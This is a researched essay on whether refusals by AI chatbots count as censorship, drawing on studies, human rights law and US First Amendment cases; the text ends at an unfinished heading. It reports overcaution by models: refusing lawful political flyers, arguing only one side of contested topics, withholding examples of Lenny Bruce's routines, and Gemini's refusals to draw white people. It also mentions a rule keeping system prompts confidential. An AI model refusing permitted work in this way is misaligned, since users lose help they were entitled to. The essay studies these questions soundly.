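# Whether Refusals by Western AI Models Are Censorship, and How Governments, Intermediaries and Liability Shape Them

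## How an AI model comes to refuse, and what "censorship" can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a request. These models, which the industry calls foundation models, power chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and other companies build their own products on them. A guardrail is any measure a developer uses to limit what a model will produce, whether in training, in instructions or in a separate filter. The most visible effect of guardrails is the refusal, a response in which the model declines the task.

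Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but people disagree about refusals of lawful requests, especially political ones. Some critics call these refusals censorship. Others see them as the ordinary choices of a publisher or manufacturer, and still others would reserve the word for cases in which a government is behind the refusal. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "censorship" means.

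### From request to answer

Suppose a user in Australia asks an AI model for a protest flyer criticising the King of Thailand. The flyer is legal in Australia, but insulting the king is a crime in Thailand. This example is based on a request in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a test of ten models by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. There are several layers between the request and the answer.

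The earliest is the training data. A developer first trains a base model to predict text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet, and chooses what the collection includes. If Thai law has kept harsh criticism of the king off the web, the training data contains little of it, though nobody at the company chose to leave it out. Something similar has happened with Chinese. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites Ahmed and Knockel's finding that even Western models avoid topics prohibited in China when the user writes in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not when the user writes in Traditional Chinese.

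A base model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and developers teach most refusals at this stage. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. If the raters mark down flyers that attack heads of state, the assistant learns to refuse to write them.

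Developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority, in descending order: root, system, developer, user and guideline. No one can override a root rule in conversation, and most root rules are prohibitions. They cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and behaviour that could "violate laws", a phrase that leaves open whose laws count when, for example, a user in Brisbane asks for criticism of the king of Thailand.

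*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) gives a rough picture of what post-training changes inside a model. The researchers trained simple classifiers on models' internal states to see whether those states reflect a topic's sensitivity to the Chinese Communist Party. On examples held back from training, the classifiers were right 73 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. Recognising a sensitive topic is therefore easy and common among models, but the behaviour that post-training attaches to that recognition differs from lab to lab and can be a refusal, a steered answer or a plain factual one. The paper infers this mechanism from the models' behaviour and does not trace the circuit directly.

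The system prompt comes next. It is text that a company places before the conversation, and one line in it against campaign material would stop the flyer without any retraining. OpenAI can add system messages to its models, and a business that builds a product on a model can add its own instructions below them. The business may not know that the system messages exist, and the user may not know about either set of instructions. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* tells the model to keep the wording private by default and to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist, unless authorised to do so. However, OpenAI promises users of its own consumer products more openness where system messages or local laws significantly change the model's behaviour.

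Filters are separate programs that check the request on its way in and the answer on its way out. They can block a flyer that the model itself would have written. Noels and colleagues queried Google's Gemini with its optional safety filters off, and again with the default settings that ordinary app users get. With the defaults on, Gemini refused more often and returned far more error messages. But the two runs used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not account for the whole gap. Cloud hosts add filters too. The Oversight Board tested models through Google's and Microsoft's clouds with those filters switched off, so its test isolates the models and misses blocks that a cloud customer's users might encounter.

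Unlike the rest, the usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with a model, governs people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as covering "the model, not the entire product", with monitoring and policy enforcement as further layers. OpenAI deals with spam, for example, mostly outside the model, because the wrong lies in what someone does with the text afterwards. Our user could therefore receive the flyer and still break the rules by using it. It may be hard to tell whether a particular use breaks them. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), who reviewed eight developers in *"That Violates My Policies"*, found the usage policies broad and vague, and very little public information about how the developers train their models.

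### Why the answer does not reveal the layer

Noels and colleagues tried to infer which layer produced a refusal from its form. They asked 14 models to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, and about 3.3 per cent of some 156,000 responses were refusals. They sorted these into three types. An error refusal is a failure message in place of an answer. A canned refusal repeats the same sentence in reply to different questions. Every other refusal is a generated refusal, which reads like the model's normal prose. They assumed that error and canned refusals come from filters and that generated refusals come from post-training.

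That guess is sensible but uncertain, because a model following a system prompt also declines in its normal prose. Some of the generated refusals were statements that the model had no information about the person, which may reflect a real lack of information or extra caution about certain figures. Noels and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to tell whether anyone intended the result.

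Asking a model why it refused does not help much. In the Oversight Board's test, models sometimes cited a rule against criticising any world leader and then wrote the same flyer about a different leader. The Board treats such explanations as unreliable and says it cannot determine what caused the refusals it recorded.

Even someone with the complete rulebook might not be able to explain a refusal, because a refusal need not correspond to any rule. OpenAI lists ways its models depart from the *Model Spec*. Training may lag behind a new version of the text, it can inadvertently teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also apply a lesson to cases its makers never meant it to cover. So the model may refuse to write the flyer because a manager at the company wanted it to, because a rater years ago disliked a similar text, or because it has grouped protest flyers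 with incitement, and the user sees the same apology in each case.

### Refusals, soft refusals and values

The model may also write something that looks like the requested flyer, with a headline and a call to civic participation, but contains no criticism of the king. This is a soft refusal, a response that seems to comply but evades, dilutes or reframes the task.

Researchers count soft refusals in different ways, and leaving them out can make two models look more alike than they are. The Oversight Board classed a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, while *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) studies only explicit refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models handle international conflicts, reports full and partial refusals separately. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), refused 21.1 per cent of the main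 prompts outright and none in part. Qwen3.5-122B, from the Chinese firm Alibaba, refused a similar share outright, 22.2 per cent, but refused a further 21.2 per cent in part.

Omissions are even harder to count, because someone has to decide what a full answer contains. Noels and colleagues base this on the models' own answers. If at least 80 per cent of the models mention, for example, that a politician is accused of a crime, the researchers class leaving it out as "soft censorship". In one group of developed countries, the models agreed on a crime for 310 people, and GPT-4o omitted it for 9 per cent of them. The measure is limited because most of the models are Western, and because some models with many omissions, including Claude, also write shorter answers.

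OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in September 2025 the company changed the refusal style in its *Model Spec* to "safe completion", in which the model helps as far as the safety limits allow instead of turning the user away. This is often better for the user, but it means that a fall in flat refusals is now weaker evidence that restrictions have eased.

Finally, a model may comply in full and still favour a side. It might write a savage flyer about one leader and a mild one about another. Open-weight models make it easier to see where such leanings arise, because researchers can compare the base model with the finished assistant without a system prompt or filter interfering. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven pairs of models in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They wrote short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft,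 swapped the countries' names and roles, and made each model choose which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They then measured the probability the model gave each answer.

Six of the seven base models were close to neutral towards China, and the seventh behaved as if it had already had some post-training. After post-training, six of the seven model families had shifted in the direction one would expect from where their developers are based. The Western models, from Meta, Google and the French firm Mistral, all became less favourable to China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted the most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

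Seven families is a small sample, and six out of seven could be luck (p = 0.125), although a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. All the models were small, and Mistral's base model gave so few usable answers that its result is not very reliable. Bladon and Bent also allow that base models may have preferences that their questions didn't reveal. Other work suggests that they do. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in reward models to the base models they are built on, and finds that the differences persist across many changes to the preference data. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of Meta's Llama 3.1, concludes that alignment training leaves the model's underlying partisan structure intact. Most likely, post-training largely determines which preferences show, while the training data supplies some of them. Neither influence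 appears to the user as a refusal they could complain about.

### What people mean by censorship

The narrowest view is that only governments censor. A 2020 post on Econlib, an economics site, defends this view with the example of a college that does not invite a Marxist to a panel. The post argues that the college is using its own property as it wishes, and that nobody would say it had censored anyone. It takes the same view of social media companies that remove posts, even when the companies behave badly.

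In *Private Censorship*, the philosopher J. P. Messina rejects both this view and the opposite view that every act of filtering is censorship, even a speaker's choice of words. He associates the latter with the literary theorist Stanley Fish, and replies that if everything counts as censorship, it is mysterious why anyone would bother with the word. Messina defines censorship by its motive, as an attempt to suppress expression because one thinks it dangerous, because it threatens a moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or because it would hurt one's own material interests. A state can do this, and so can a broadcaster, an employer or a crowd of students burning books.

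Motive also separates the censor from the editor. A newspaper turns down most of what it receives because it has limited space and wants the best pieces. When CBS cut a musical number about Chinese censorship from one of its dramas, it was protecting its business, and Messina counts that as censorship. The Washington Examiner review *Does it take a government to censor?* objects that his definition is too wide, since it covers any editor who drops a piece for commercial reasons, including cases that worry nobody. This objection is especially relevant to AI developers, which are businesses and rarely act without a commercial reason. OpenAI, for example, lists protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Refusing a flyer for that reason, or because it was considered dangerous, would be censorship in Messina's sense, but a refusal caused by an accident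 of training would not be, because nobody tried to suppress the flyer.

Messina treats whether something is censorship and whether it is wrong as separate questions. On his view, if CBS had cut a scene showing viewers how to build a bomb, just before a tense political rally, it would have censored the scene and been right to do so.

People also use the word "censorship" when nobody blocks anything but speakers keep quiet out of fear. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that social pressure could be harder to escape than the law. *Private Censorship* takes up the point but distinguishes such silence from the ordinary restraint of a person trying to be clear. With AI, users may stop asking questions out of fear, and a developer may restrict more than any law requires because it fears an official, a lawsuit or a scandal. Such a developer suppresses other people's speech while under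 pressure itself, which is one reason the argument over the word is so confused.

Technical papers mostly use "censorship" more loosely. Noels and colleagues do not require intent, and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* defines censorship as a refusal tied to the suppression of politically sensitive content. A "censorship rate" in this literature is a count of outputs, so it is not evidence that anyone meant to silence people.

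### Two legal yardsticks

The First Amendment to the US Constitution covers censorship in the narrow sense, suppression by the state. It forbids government censorship but generally leaves private institutions free to restrict speech, according to the free-speech group FIRE's introduction to its podcast episode *'Private Censorship' with J.P. Messina*. Under the requirement lawyers call state action, the Amendment limits only conduct attributable to government. If a developer decides by itself that its model will not write the flyer, the user has no First Amendment claim against the developer. If an official pressured the developer, separate legal tests apply to that informal pressure, known as jawboning.

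International human rights law is broader. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, so it covers the user's interest in obtaining the flyer as well as in handing it out. The treaty binds states. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, gives political expression especially strong protection and considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with the treaty, so Thailand's rule fails this standard regardless of what any company does.

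Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, address harms they are involved in, including those linked to them through business relationships, and look for ways to honour international standards when local demands conflict with them. The principles are not law, so a user could not sue under them. Together with Article 19, they match the broader sense of censorship, suppression by any powerful body. They go beyond Messina in one respect, because a company can harm rights without intending to. Not every refusal breaches them. The Oversight Board, which applies them to Meta, holds for example that companies should take down content that incites violence.

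Neither standard has a separate category for silence out of fear. Under the First Amendment, fear matters when the government causes it. Under the Guiding Principles, a developer that restricts lawful speech out of caution remains responsible for the effect on its users, whatever it feared.

Developers have only partly adopted this second standard. A University of Oxford commentary on Claude's constitution finds some overlap with human rights, including privacy, equal treatment and access to information. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues judged that the usage policies they reviewed were not robustly grounded in international human rights law.

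## The case that refusals are censorship, whoever sets them

Some critics call a refusal censorship even when no government was involved, because the user goes without the text either way. Jacob Mchangama and Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, have made this case most fully. In an article for The Conversation, they wrote that chatbots "often censor output when dealing with issues the companies deem controversial". They argue that a handful of powerful firms owe their users more freedom than they give them, but they do not accuse the firms of breaking any law.

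### From vague rules to a duty

*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) compares the terms of service and usage policies of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with Article 19. Under that article, a restriction on expression must pass three tests. Legality requires a rule clear enough for people to know in advance what it forbids. Legitimacy requires that the restriction aim to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Necessity requires that the restriction be the least intrusive means that will work and proportionate to the interest at stake. Because companies do not pass laws, the paper treats each company's public policy as its law.

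All six policies failed on legality. Under this standard, a clear hate-speech rule tells users whom it protects, what harm it aims to prevent, what kinds of content it covers and whether it exempts anyone, such as journalists. None of the six was precise on any of these four points. Anthropic listed protected traits but ended the list with "any other identifying trait", and Google banned content that "promotes or encourages hatred". Someone who wants help with a speech against immigration cannot tell from that phrase whether Google permits it. The misinformation rules neither defined the term properly nor named the harm. Calvet-Bademunt reviewed eight providers' disinformation rules as they stood in January 2026 and still found vague prohibitions and poorly specified harms.

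To judge whether restrictions are necessary, the 2024 report uses the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations guide to distinguishing incitement from protected speech. The plan's criteria are the social and political context, the speaker's status, the intent to incite, the content and form of the speech, how far it spreads, and how likely and imminent the harm is. Spread and likelihood of harm give less reason to restrict a chatbot, because its answer usually goes only to the person who asked. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama conclude that chatbots should have looser rules than social media, and that most limits on hate speech should apply where people publish. But they found that the chatbots' rules were broader than those of the big platforms, even though the platforms had expanded their own rules from protecting fewer than five categories of people on average in 2011 to 12 in 2020.

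The refusals also covered lawful opinions that many people hold. In a small trial, chatbots refused about 40 per cent of requests on contested topics. Most would write a Facebook post in favour of letting transgender women play in women's tournaments, but none would write one against it. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 69 per cent of Americans said transgender athletes should compete only on teams matching their birth gender. The researchers who ran the trial tried each prompt once and call their evidence anecdotal.

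Finally, every major free chatbot the researchers looked at had restrictive rules, so a user turned away by one would probably find similar rules at the next. They had no reliable market-share data, but thought it safe to assume that a few firms dominated the market.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama grant that these firms have their own free speech rights, sensible business reasons for caution and no legal obligation to follow human rights law. They ask the firms to adopt a "free-speech culture", which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues later defined as a model's willingness to foster open dialogue and engage with diverse perspectives. A firm with such a culture would publicly commit to free expression, publish regular reviews of how its rules affect users, and add context or counterarguments to an answer before it considered refusing.

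One step in this argument has weakened since 2024. The policies remained vague, but the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now refuse much less, so vague wording was probably not the main cause of the refusals. There was already some sign of this in the 2024 trial, where OpenAI's tool for checking text against its usage policies flagged only one of the 28 prompts, while ChatGPT refused eight. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues still want clear rules, because a company without them can become restrictive again with no warning. The 2024 report adds that a company with vague rules has no firm policy to cite when an official pressures it. Both are good reasons to write better policies, but they concern what a company might do later and don't show that its present rules are silencing anyone.

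### Before there is anything to publish

A chatbot's refusal comes earlier than a social media takedown, while the person is still drafting or trying to find something out. In FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, Mchangama calls the thinking behind such refusals "Preemptive Safetyism", which treats some speech as harmful in itself and tries to block it before it exists. Mchangama prefers "User Empowerment", which treats the model as a tool and would have the law punish people who use it for fraud or harassment but leave controversial topics alone.

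In *The Future of Censorship Is AI Generated*, a February 2024 essay in Time, Mchangama and the computer scientist Jules White describe asking ChatGPT and Gemini about Lenny Bruce, an American comedian who was convicted of obscenity for his routines and posthumously pardoned in 2003. Both chatbots praised Bruce for pushing the boundaries of free speech but refused to give examples of how he did so. ChatGPT explained that it shared information only in a way that was "respectful and appropriate for all users". Mchangama and White were asking about the history of comedy, with no audience to protect, and they got a favourable verdict on Bruce without the material they needed to judge him for themselves.

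Some of these critics speak of freedom of thought as well as freedom of speech because of cases like this. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre argues that both freedoms depend on access to information and that unfiltered information is becoming hard to find. Calvet-Bademunt makes a similar point in the same article about people who rely on AI to satisfy their curiosity.

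The obvious objection is that a refusal leaves people free to think and write what they like. Mchangama and White admit that Bruce's routines are on YouTube. A platform that deletes a post takes away the speaker's audience, but a chatbot that refuses only withholds help, like a ghostwriter who turns down a job, and we do not usually call that censorship. Whether this comparison holds depends on how much people come to need the help, and many now use chatbots to look things up, which few people need a ghostwriter to do.

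The legal right to receive information doesn't settle whether a company's own refusals are censorship either. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a chatbot programmed not to answer some questions would infringe its users' rights, but it raises the question because a state has regulated the chatbot. The paper discusses one reading of the right under which governments must not regulate information providers too heavily. The European Convention on Human Rights similarly protects receiving information "without interference by public authority". On this reading, users have a claim if a law stops the chatbot from discussing abortion, but not if the developer alone makes that decision. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt therefore have to rely on the softer responsibility that human rights standards place on companies.

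### One rule in many products

A developer's decision about a foundation model can affect every product that runs on it, whereas a newspaper's decision to reject an article applies only to that newspaper. In Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here’s why that matters*, Mchangama warns that limits "baked into AI" also end up in search, email and word processing. The Time essay speculates about a word processor that stops its owner from criticising, or even reporting on, a topic that its built-in AI classes as harmful. Mchangama and White noted in 2024, however, that Word and Gmail still let people write and send things that ChatGPT and Gemini might not have written for them.

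In *An Export We Don't Want*, Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, bases the argument on the Board's tests. He points out that governments, companies and international organisations are building public services and products on these models. If a model has picked up a repressive state's speech restrictions, everything built on it may have them too. Unlike Messina, Suzor does not require a motive, and says that this could amount to censorship by proxy, in which a state suppresses speech through a private firm, whether "deliberate or not".

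The same rule may also apply in many countries at once, because many technology companies have one set of policies for the whole world, as The Future of Free Speech notes. Generative AI reaches more than a billion people, and looking for information became its leading use in six countries in 2025, according to *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026). Even people who never open a chatbot read AI summaries above their search results. The Council of Europe's *New Guidance Note on Generative AI Implications for Freedom of Expression* lists "standardisation of expression" among the effects it examines.

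I think this is the best of the arguments specific to AI, because it doesn't depend on any single refusal being outrageous. A thousand editors with different prejudices will together print most ideas. But if a thousand products run on one model, an idea that the model avoids may be missing from all of them, even though none of the companies selling them chose to leave it out.

This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a developer's rules still apply in the finished product. Some do, such as OpenAI's root rules, but business customers can change many of the defaults. The second is that the big developers have similar rules, which was a fair description in early 2024 but is less accurate now. By the autumn of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had no policy on hate speech or disinformation, and its Grok 4 answered every prompt in the repeat test by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues.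 As a remedy, Mchangama proposes more open-weight models, so that no single company can become a choke point.

### Gemini's images and the conservative charge

American conservatives more specifically accuse developers of building progressive values into their models. Their most famous example is from February 2024, when users found that Google's Gemini often drew people of colour in historical scenes where the people had been white. It also refused specific requests to draw white people, including historical figures. Musk and others spread the examples on X. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

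Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a company blog post on 23 February 2024. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was treating harmless requests as sensitive. Google let users generate pictures of people again at the end of August 2024, starting with paying users, with a new image model, Imagen 3. Mchangama and White thought Google's original intention was probably good, since earlier image generators tended to produce stereotyped pictures of women and minorities.

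The conservatives have a point about the tuning. Google decided how pictures should represent people and applied that judgement without telling users, which changed what they received. But users still got a picture, so this was rewriting. The refusals to draw white people look more like censorship, though Google says nobody intended them. If that is true, they are censorship only to a critic who defines it by effect rather than motive.

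The text chatbots of the time provide some further support. In Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's trial, whenever a chatbot would argue only one side of a question, it was the side closer to American progressives. This happened with transgender athletes, abortion and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory and, in one chatbot each, with measures against racism and quotas for women. The trial was small, and Claude refused every request for a Facebook post, whichever side the post was meant to support.

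Since then, the charge has spread from refusals to answers that conservatives dislike. In a July 2025 letter, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* treats the letter as an official's attempt to make a model's output fit a political preference. Bailey objected to something ChatGPT did say, which is hardly "censorship" unless every slanted answer counts as suppressing the answer it replaced.

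Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt agree with conservatives that chatbots have refused one side of some arguments, but they want the government to stay out of it. In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* (2025), they describe the Trump administration's campaign for "neutral" models as a significant risk to free expression. In July 2026, The Future of Free Speech (2026) opposed a proposal by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to treat the "suppression of accuracy" in AI as a possible deception of consumers. It argued that the proposal would make the government the arbiter of truth.

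### Is every editor a censor?

If declining to produce a lawful text is censorship, then newspapers, publishers and greeting-card companies routinely censor people. This definition is even more of a problem for AI, because developers cannot avoid shaping what a model writes. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) accepts that all alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developer intends, suppresses or alters output in some way. If all alignment were condemned as censorship, only the base model, which has not had this training, would be acceptable.

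Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt do not object to every refusal. In their 2025 update with Isabelle Anzabi, they call safeguards "both natural and necessary" and ask only whether the safeguards are clear and proportionate. They also exclude chatbots with a narrow purpose. An airline's customer-service bot that won't discuss abortion raises no free-speech problem, because people use it to ask about their flights. Companies market ChatGPT and its rivals for learning, research and creative work on almost any subject, so a refusal from one of them withholds help that users had reason to expect.

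This is a better answer to the editor comparison than it may look. People buy a magazine for its editor's selection of what to publish under the magazine's name. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best arguments against abortion has already selected what to read, and may be the only person who ever reads the reply. Still, the answer depends heavily on marketing, because a developer that openly sold a cautious assistant for families could justifiably refuse the same request.

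The other reply is that AI firms have market power, which Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt say makes them different from other companies. An editor's rejection matters less when there are other editors. But if a refusal is censorship only when the firm has market power, the same refusal would be censorship by OpenAI and ordinary editing by a start-up, and OpenAI's refusals would stop being censorship once it had enough competitors. I don't think that is absurd, since we judge monopolies differently in other areas, but it is a narrower claim than that a refusal is censorship whoever sets it.

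The argument that refusals are censorship is also in tension with what their organisation has told the government. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argue that generative AI outputs are protected expression, and cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about how social media platforms select and arrange posts. A developer could use the same case to defend its refusals as editing. The two positions are compatible if the developer has a legal right to refuse and a moral duty to use that right sparingly. Similarly, someone can defend a newspaper's right to print letters from only one party and still criticise it for doing so. But in that case, the three tests in Article 19 only separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, and another test is needed to decide which refusals are censorship.

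*The Alignment Community* offers a narrower test. It counts suppressing or altering output as misuse if this violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors to the detriment of billions of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. This test would exclude most ordinary safety training, but it might still cover a great deal, because a developer that quietly avoids a subject to escape bad headlines also serves itself to the detriment of its users.

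### Political speech, weapons and images of child abuse

All of these critics agree that models should refuse some requests. The 2024 report accepts that developers must stop chatbots from producing bomb-making manuals, plans for school shootings, malware and sexual images of children. The Time essay adds chemical and biological weapons, and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anzabi argues that Article 19 is useful because it allows action against images of child abuse while protecting political speech.

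The distinction has a principled basis. Instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous once one person has them, and making sexual images of children is itself a crime. A post arguing that abortion should be illegal has no effect until somebody publishes it, and then mostly by persuading people. If content can do harm only once it is published, limits can apply at publication rather than when it is written.

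Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama separate "hard-core" hate speech, which aims to dehumanise or harm people, from "soft" hate speech, which may hurt them but isn't meant to. They admit that there is no bright line between the two, but a developer has to draw one somewhere. With AI, one person can now generate ten thousand different posts as easily as one, and dealing with hate speech only at publication underrates that change. The 2024 report recognises that a developer might refuse to write such posts to make contentious content slightly harder to produce and to limit polarisation, but replies that refusing restricts users' autonomy and can make people with those views look unacceptable. The Conversation article adds that refusals may drive users to chatbots that specialise in hateful content.

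Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues offer a workable compromise on false information. If a user asks whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, the chatbot may give the most reliable information it has or set out the range of views. If the user wants a post arguing that it did leak, the company should refuse only if the refusal passes the Article 19 tests, and the chatbot can often write the post and include the relevant facts alongside it. Mchangama also points to studies that found no evidence that a wave of deepfakes swayed the 2024 elections in places such as the US, Europe and India. Those findings are reassuring about 2024, but the models have improved a great deal since.

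The public is more cautious than the critics. In a Future of Free Speech survey of 33 countries, fewer than half of respondents in every country supported letting AI produce content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Mchangama answers that democracies must protect basic freedoms even when majorities dislike the results. This is a convincing reply to a government that wants to ban such content, but less so to a company, which can say that it is giving most of its customers what they want.

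## The case that refusals are editorial choice or product design

A company may also decline to write something because it doesn't want to, and many people think it has that right. On this view, a developer whose model won't write a flyer against the King of Thailand has censored nobody, just as a ghostwriter who turns down a job has censored nobody. Calling the refusal censorship assumes that the user was entitled to the developer's work, and we rarely assume this about people who work with words.

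Some defenders of refusals treat the developer as an editor whose decisions about what its model writes express a view of what is worth writing. Others treat it as a manufacturer limiting what its product does, much as a scooter rental firm might cap its scooters' speed. Riders may dislike the cap, but it doesn't violate their civil liberties. On either view, refusals are not censorship, but the legal consequences differ. American law shields editors from government interference, while manufacturers are liable for defects in what they sell.

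Defenders also worry that if a refusal were censorship, the obvious remedy would be to make the developer answer, and a government would then decide what a private company writes.

### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could filter, rank and label their users' posts. Texas forbade platforms to "censor" a user's expression because of its viewpoint, and defined the word broadly enough to cover showing a post to fewer people. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. One appeals court mostly agreed with NetChoice, but another ruled that the platforms' moderation was not speech.

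In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court set aside both appeals court rulings on procedural grounds. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, but neither appeals court had worked out everything they covered, such as direct messages, before weighing the unconstitutional uses against the legitimate ones. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained why Texas would probably lose if it applied its law to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

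She relied on older cases. The Court had ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from candidates it had criticised, and that California could not make a utility put a consumer group's material in its billing envelopes. It had also ruled that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. The Court once upheld rules that made cable operators carry local television stations, but those rules were meant to keep the stations in business, not to balance opinions.

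Kagan concluded that choosing which of other people's words to include in a collection is expressive. It made no difference that the platforms carry nearly everything, or that nobody would mistake a single post for Facebook's own opinion. Texas also could not justify its law by saying it wanted a better mix of views. Texas had described the law as a ban on viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. Kagan answered that the Court uses that phrase for what governments may not do, and that private companies may decide which views to convey.

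A developer could use the same reasoning to argue that a state law requiring every model to write flyers both for and against each head of state would override the developer's choices for the sake of balance, which is the purpose the Court rejected. However, the Court has ruled that a shopping mall had to let people hand out leaflets and that law schools had to admit military recruiters, because neither the mall nor the schools' recruiting services were expressing anything. The editorial argument therefore works only if a developer is expressing something when it decides what its model will write.

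Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Moody* applies. The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing in Reason (2025), concludes that platforms have the same broad power over their curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages. EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief in the case, thinks the Court protected a surprisingly narrow class of activities. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, wrote that the only binding holding was that NetChoice had not yet proved its case. He also referred to the platforms' "content-censorship" decisions, a term the justices did not agree on using.

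### When software makes the choice

In a footnote to her opinion, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior, without any independent content standards. A court in the District of Columbia later relied on this footnote when it declined to dismiss a case against Meta.

In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, even when an algorithm they wrote finds and deletes most of them. But she questioned whether any human has chosen to exclude a particular view when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model works out what "hateful" means. Alito had a similar doubt, and quoted an article saying that even the people who build such systems don't really understand the decisions the systems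 make. Barrett's doubts matter because she was one of only five justices who joined the part of *Moody* that applied the principles to Facebook and YouTube.

Her contrast fits refusals well. When a model declines a request because of one of OpenAI's root rules, it applies a decision that people made and wrote down. When it refuses to write a protest flyer because training has led it to confuse protest with incitement, nobody made that decision. The company could reply that it chose the training method and accepted some errors, but that is a weaker claim to editorial judgement. Published rules help a developer make the stronger claim, because Kagan treated the platforms' community standards as evidence of the judgements behind their feeds, and a document like OpenAI's *Model Spec* could serve the same purpose.

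In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose allowed claims against several large technology companies to continue. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which fiercely criticizes the ruling, says it protects a company's decision to block speech but not to recommend it. If courts applied that distinction to chatbots, a developer's refusals might have more protection than its answers.

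### Whose speech is it?

People wrote the posts in *Moody*, but a model composes new text, so a court first has to decide whether that text is speech and, if so, whose speech it is.

One view is that a model's output is the developer's speech. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as speech is clearly better than letting the government determine which outputs a model may give. FIRE compares the engineers who build a model, and the users who prompt it, to writers, directors and journalists. The comparison is partly apt, because developers work hard on a model's tone, habits and treatment of contested subjects. But unlike most writers, they don't see a particular answer before the user reads it.

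The speech may instead belong to the user, who thinks of the flyer, asks for it, edits it and hands it out. This naturally describes someone using a tool, but it doesn't help a developer defend a refusal. It makes the developer closer to a typewriter maker than to an editor, and most people would find it strange if a typewriter would not type certain sentences.

Model output might also have constitutional protection even if it is nobody's speech, because people have a right to receive information. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, thinks the First Amendment probably covers output either as the company's speech or through this right. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that without such protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders.

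Some parts of a chatbot may be expressive while others are not. At a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of EPIC said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, and rejected both the idea that everything a chatbot produces is speech and the idea that none of it is. This seems right, because a company's rule about how its model should discuss abortion looks much like an editorial policy, while an animation that makes the chatbot appear to be typing does not.

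### Garcia v. Character Technologies

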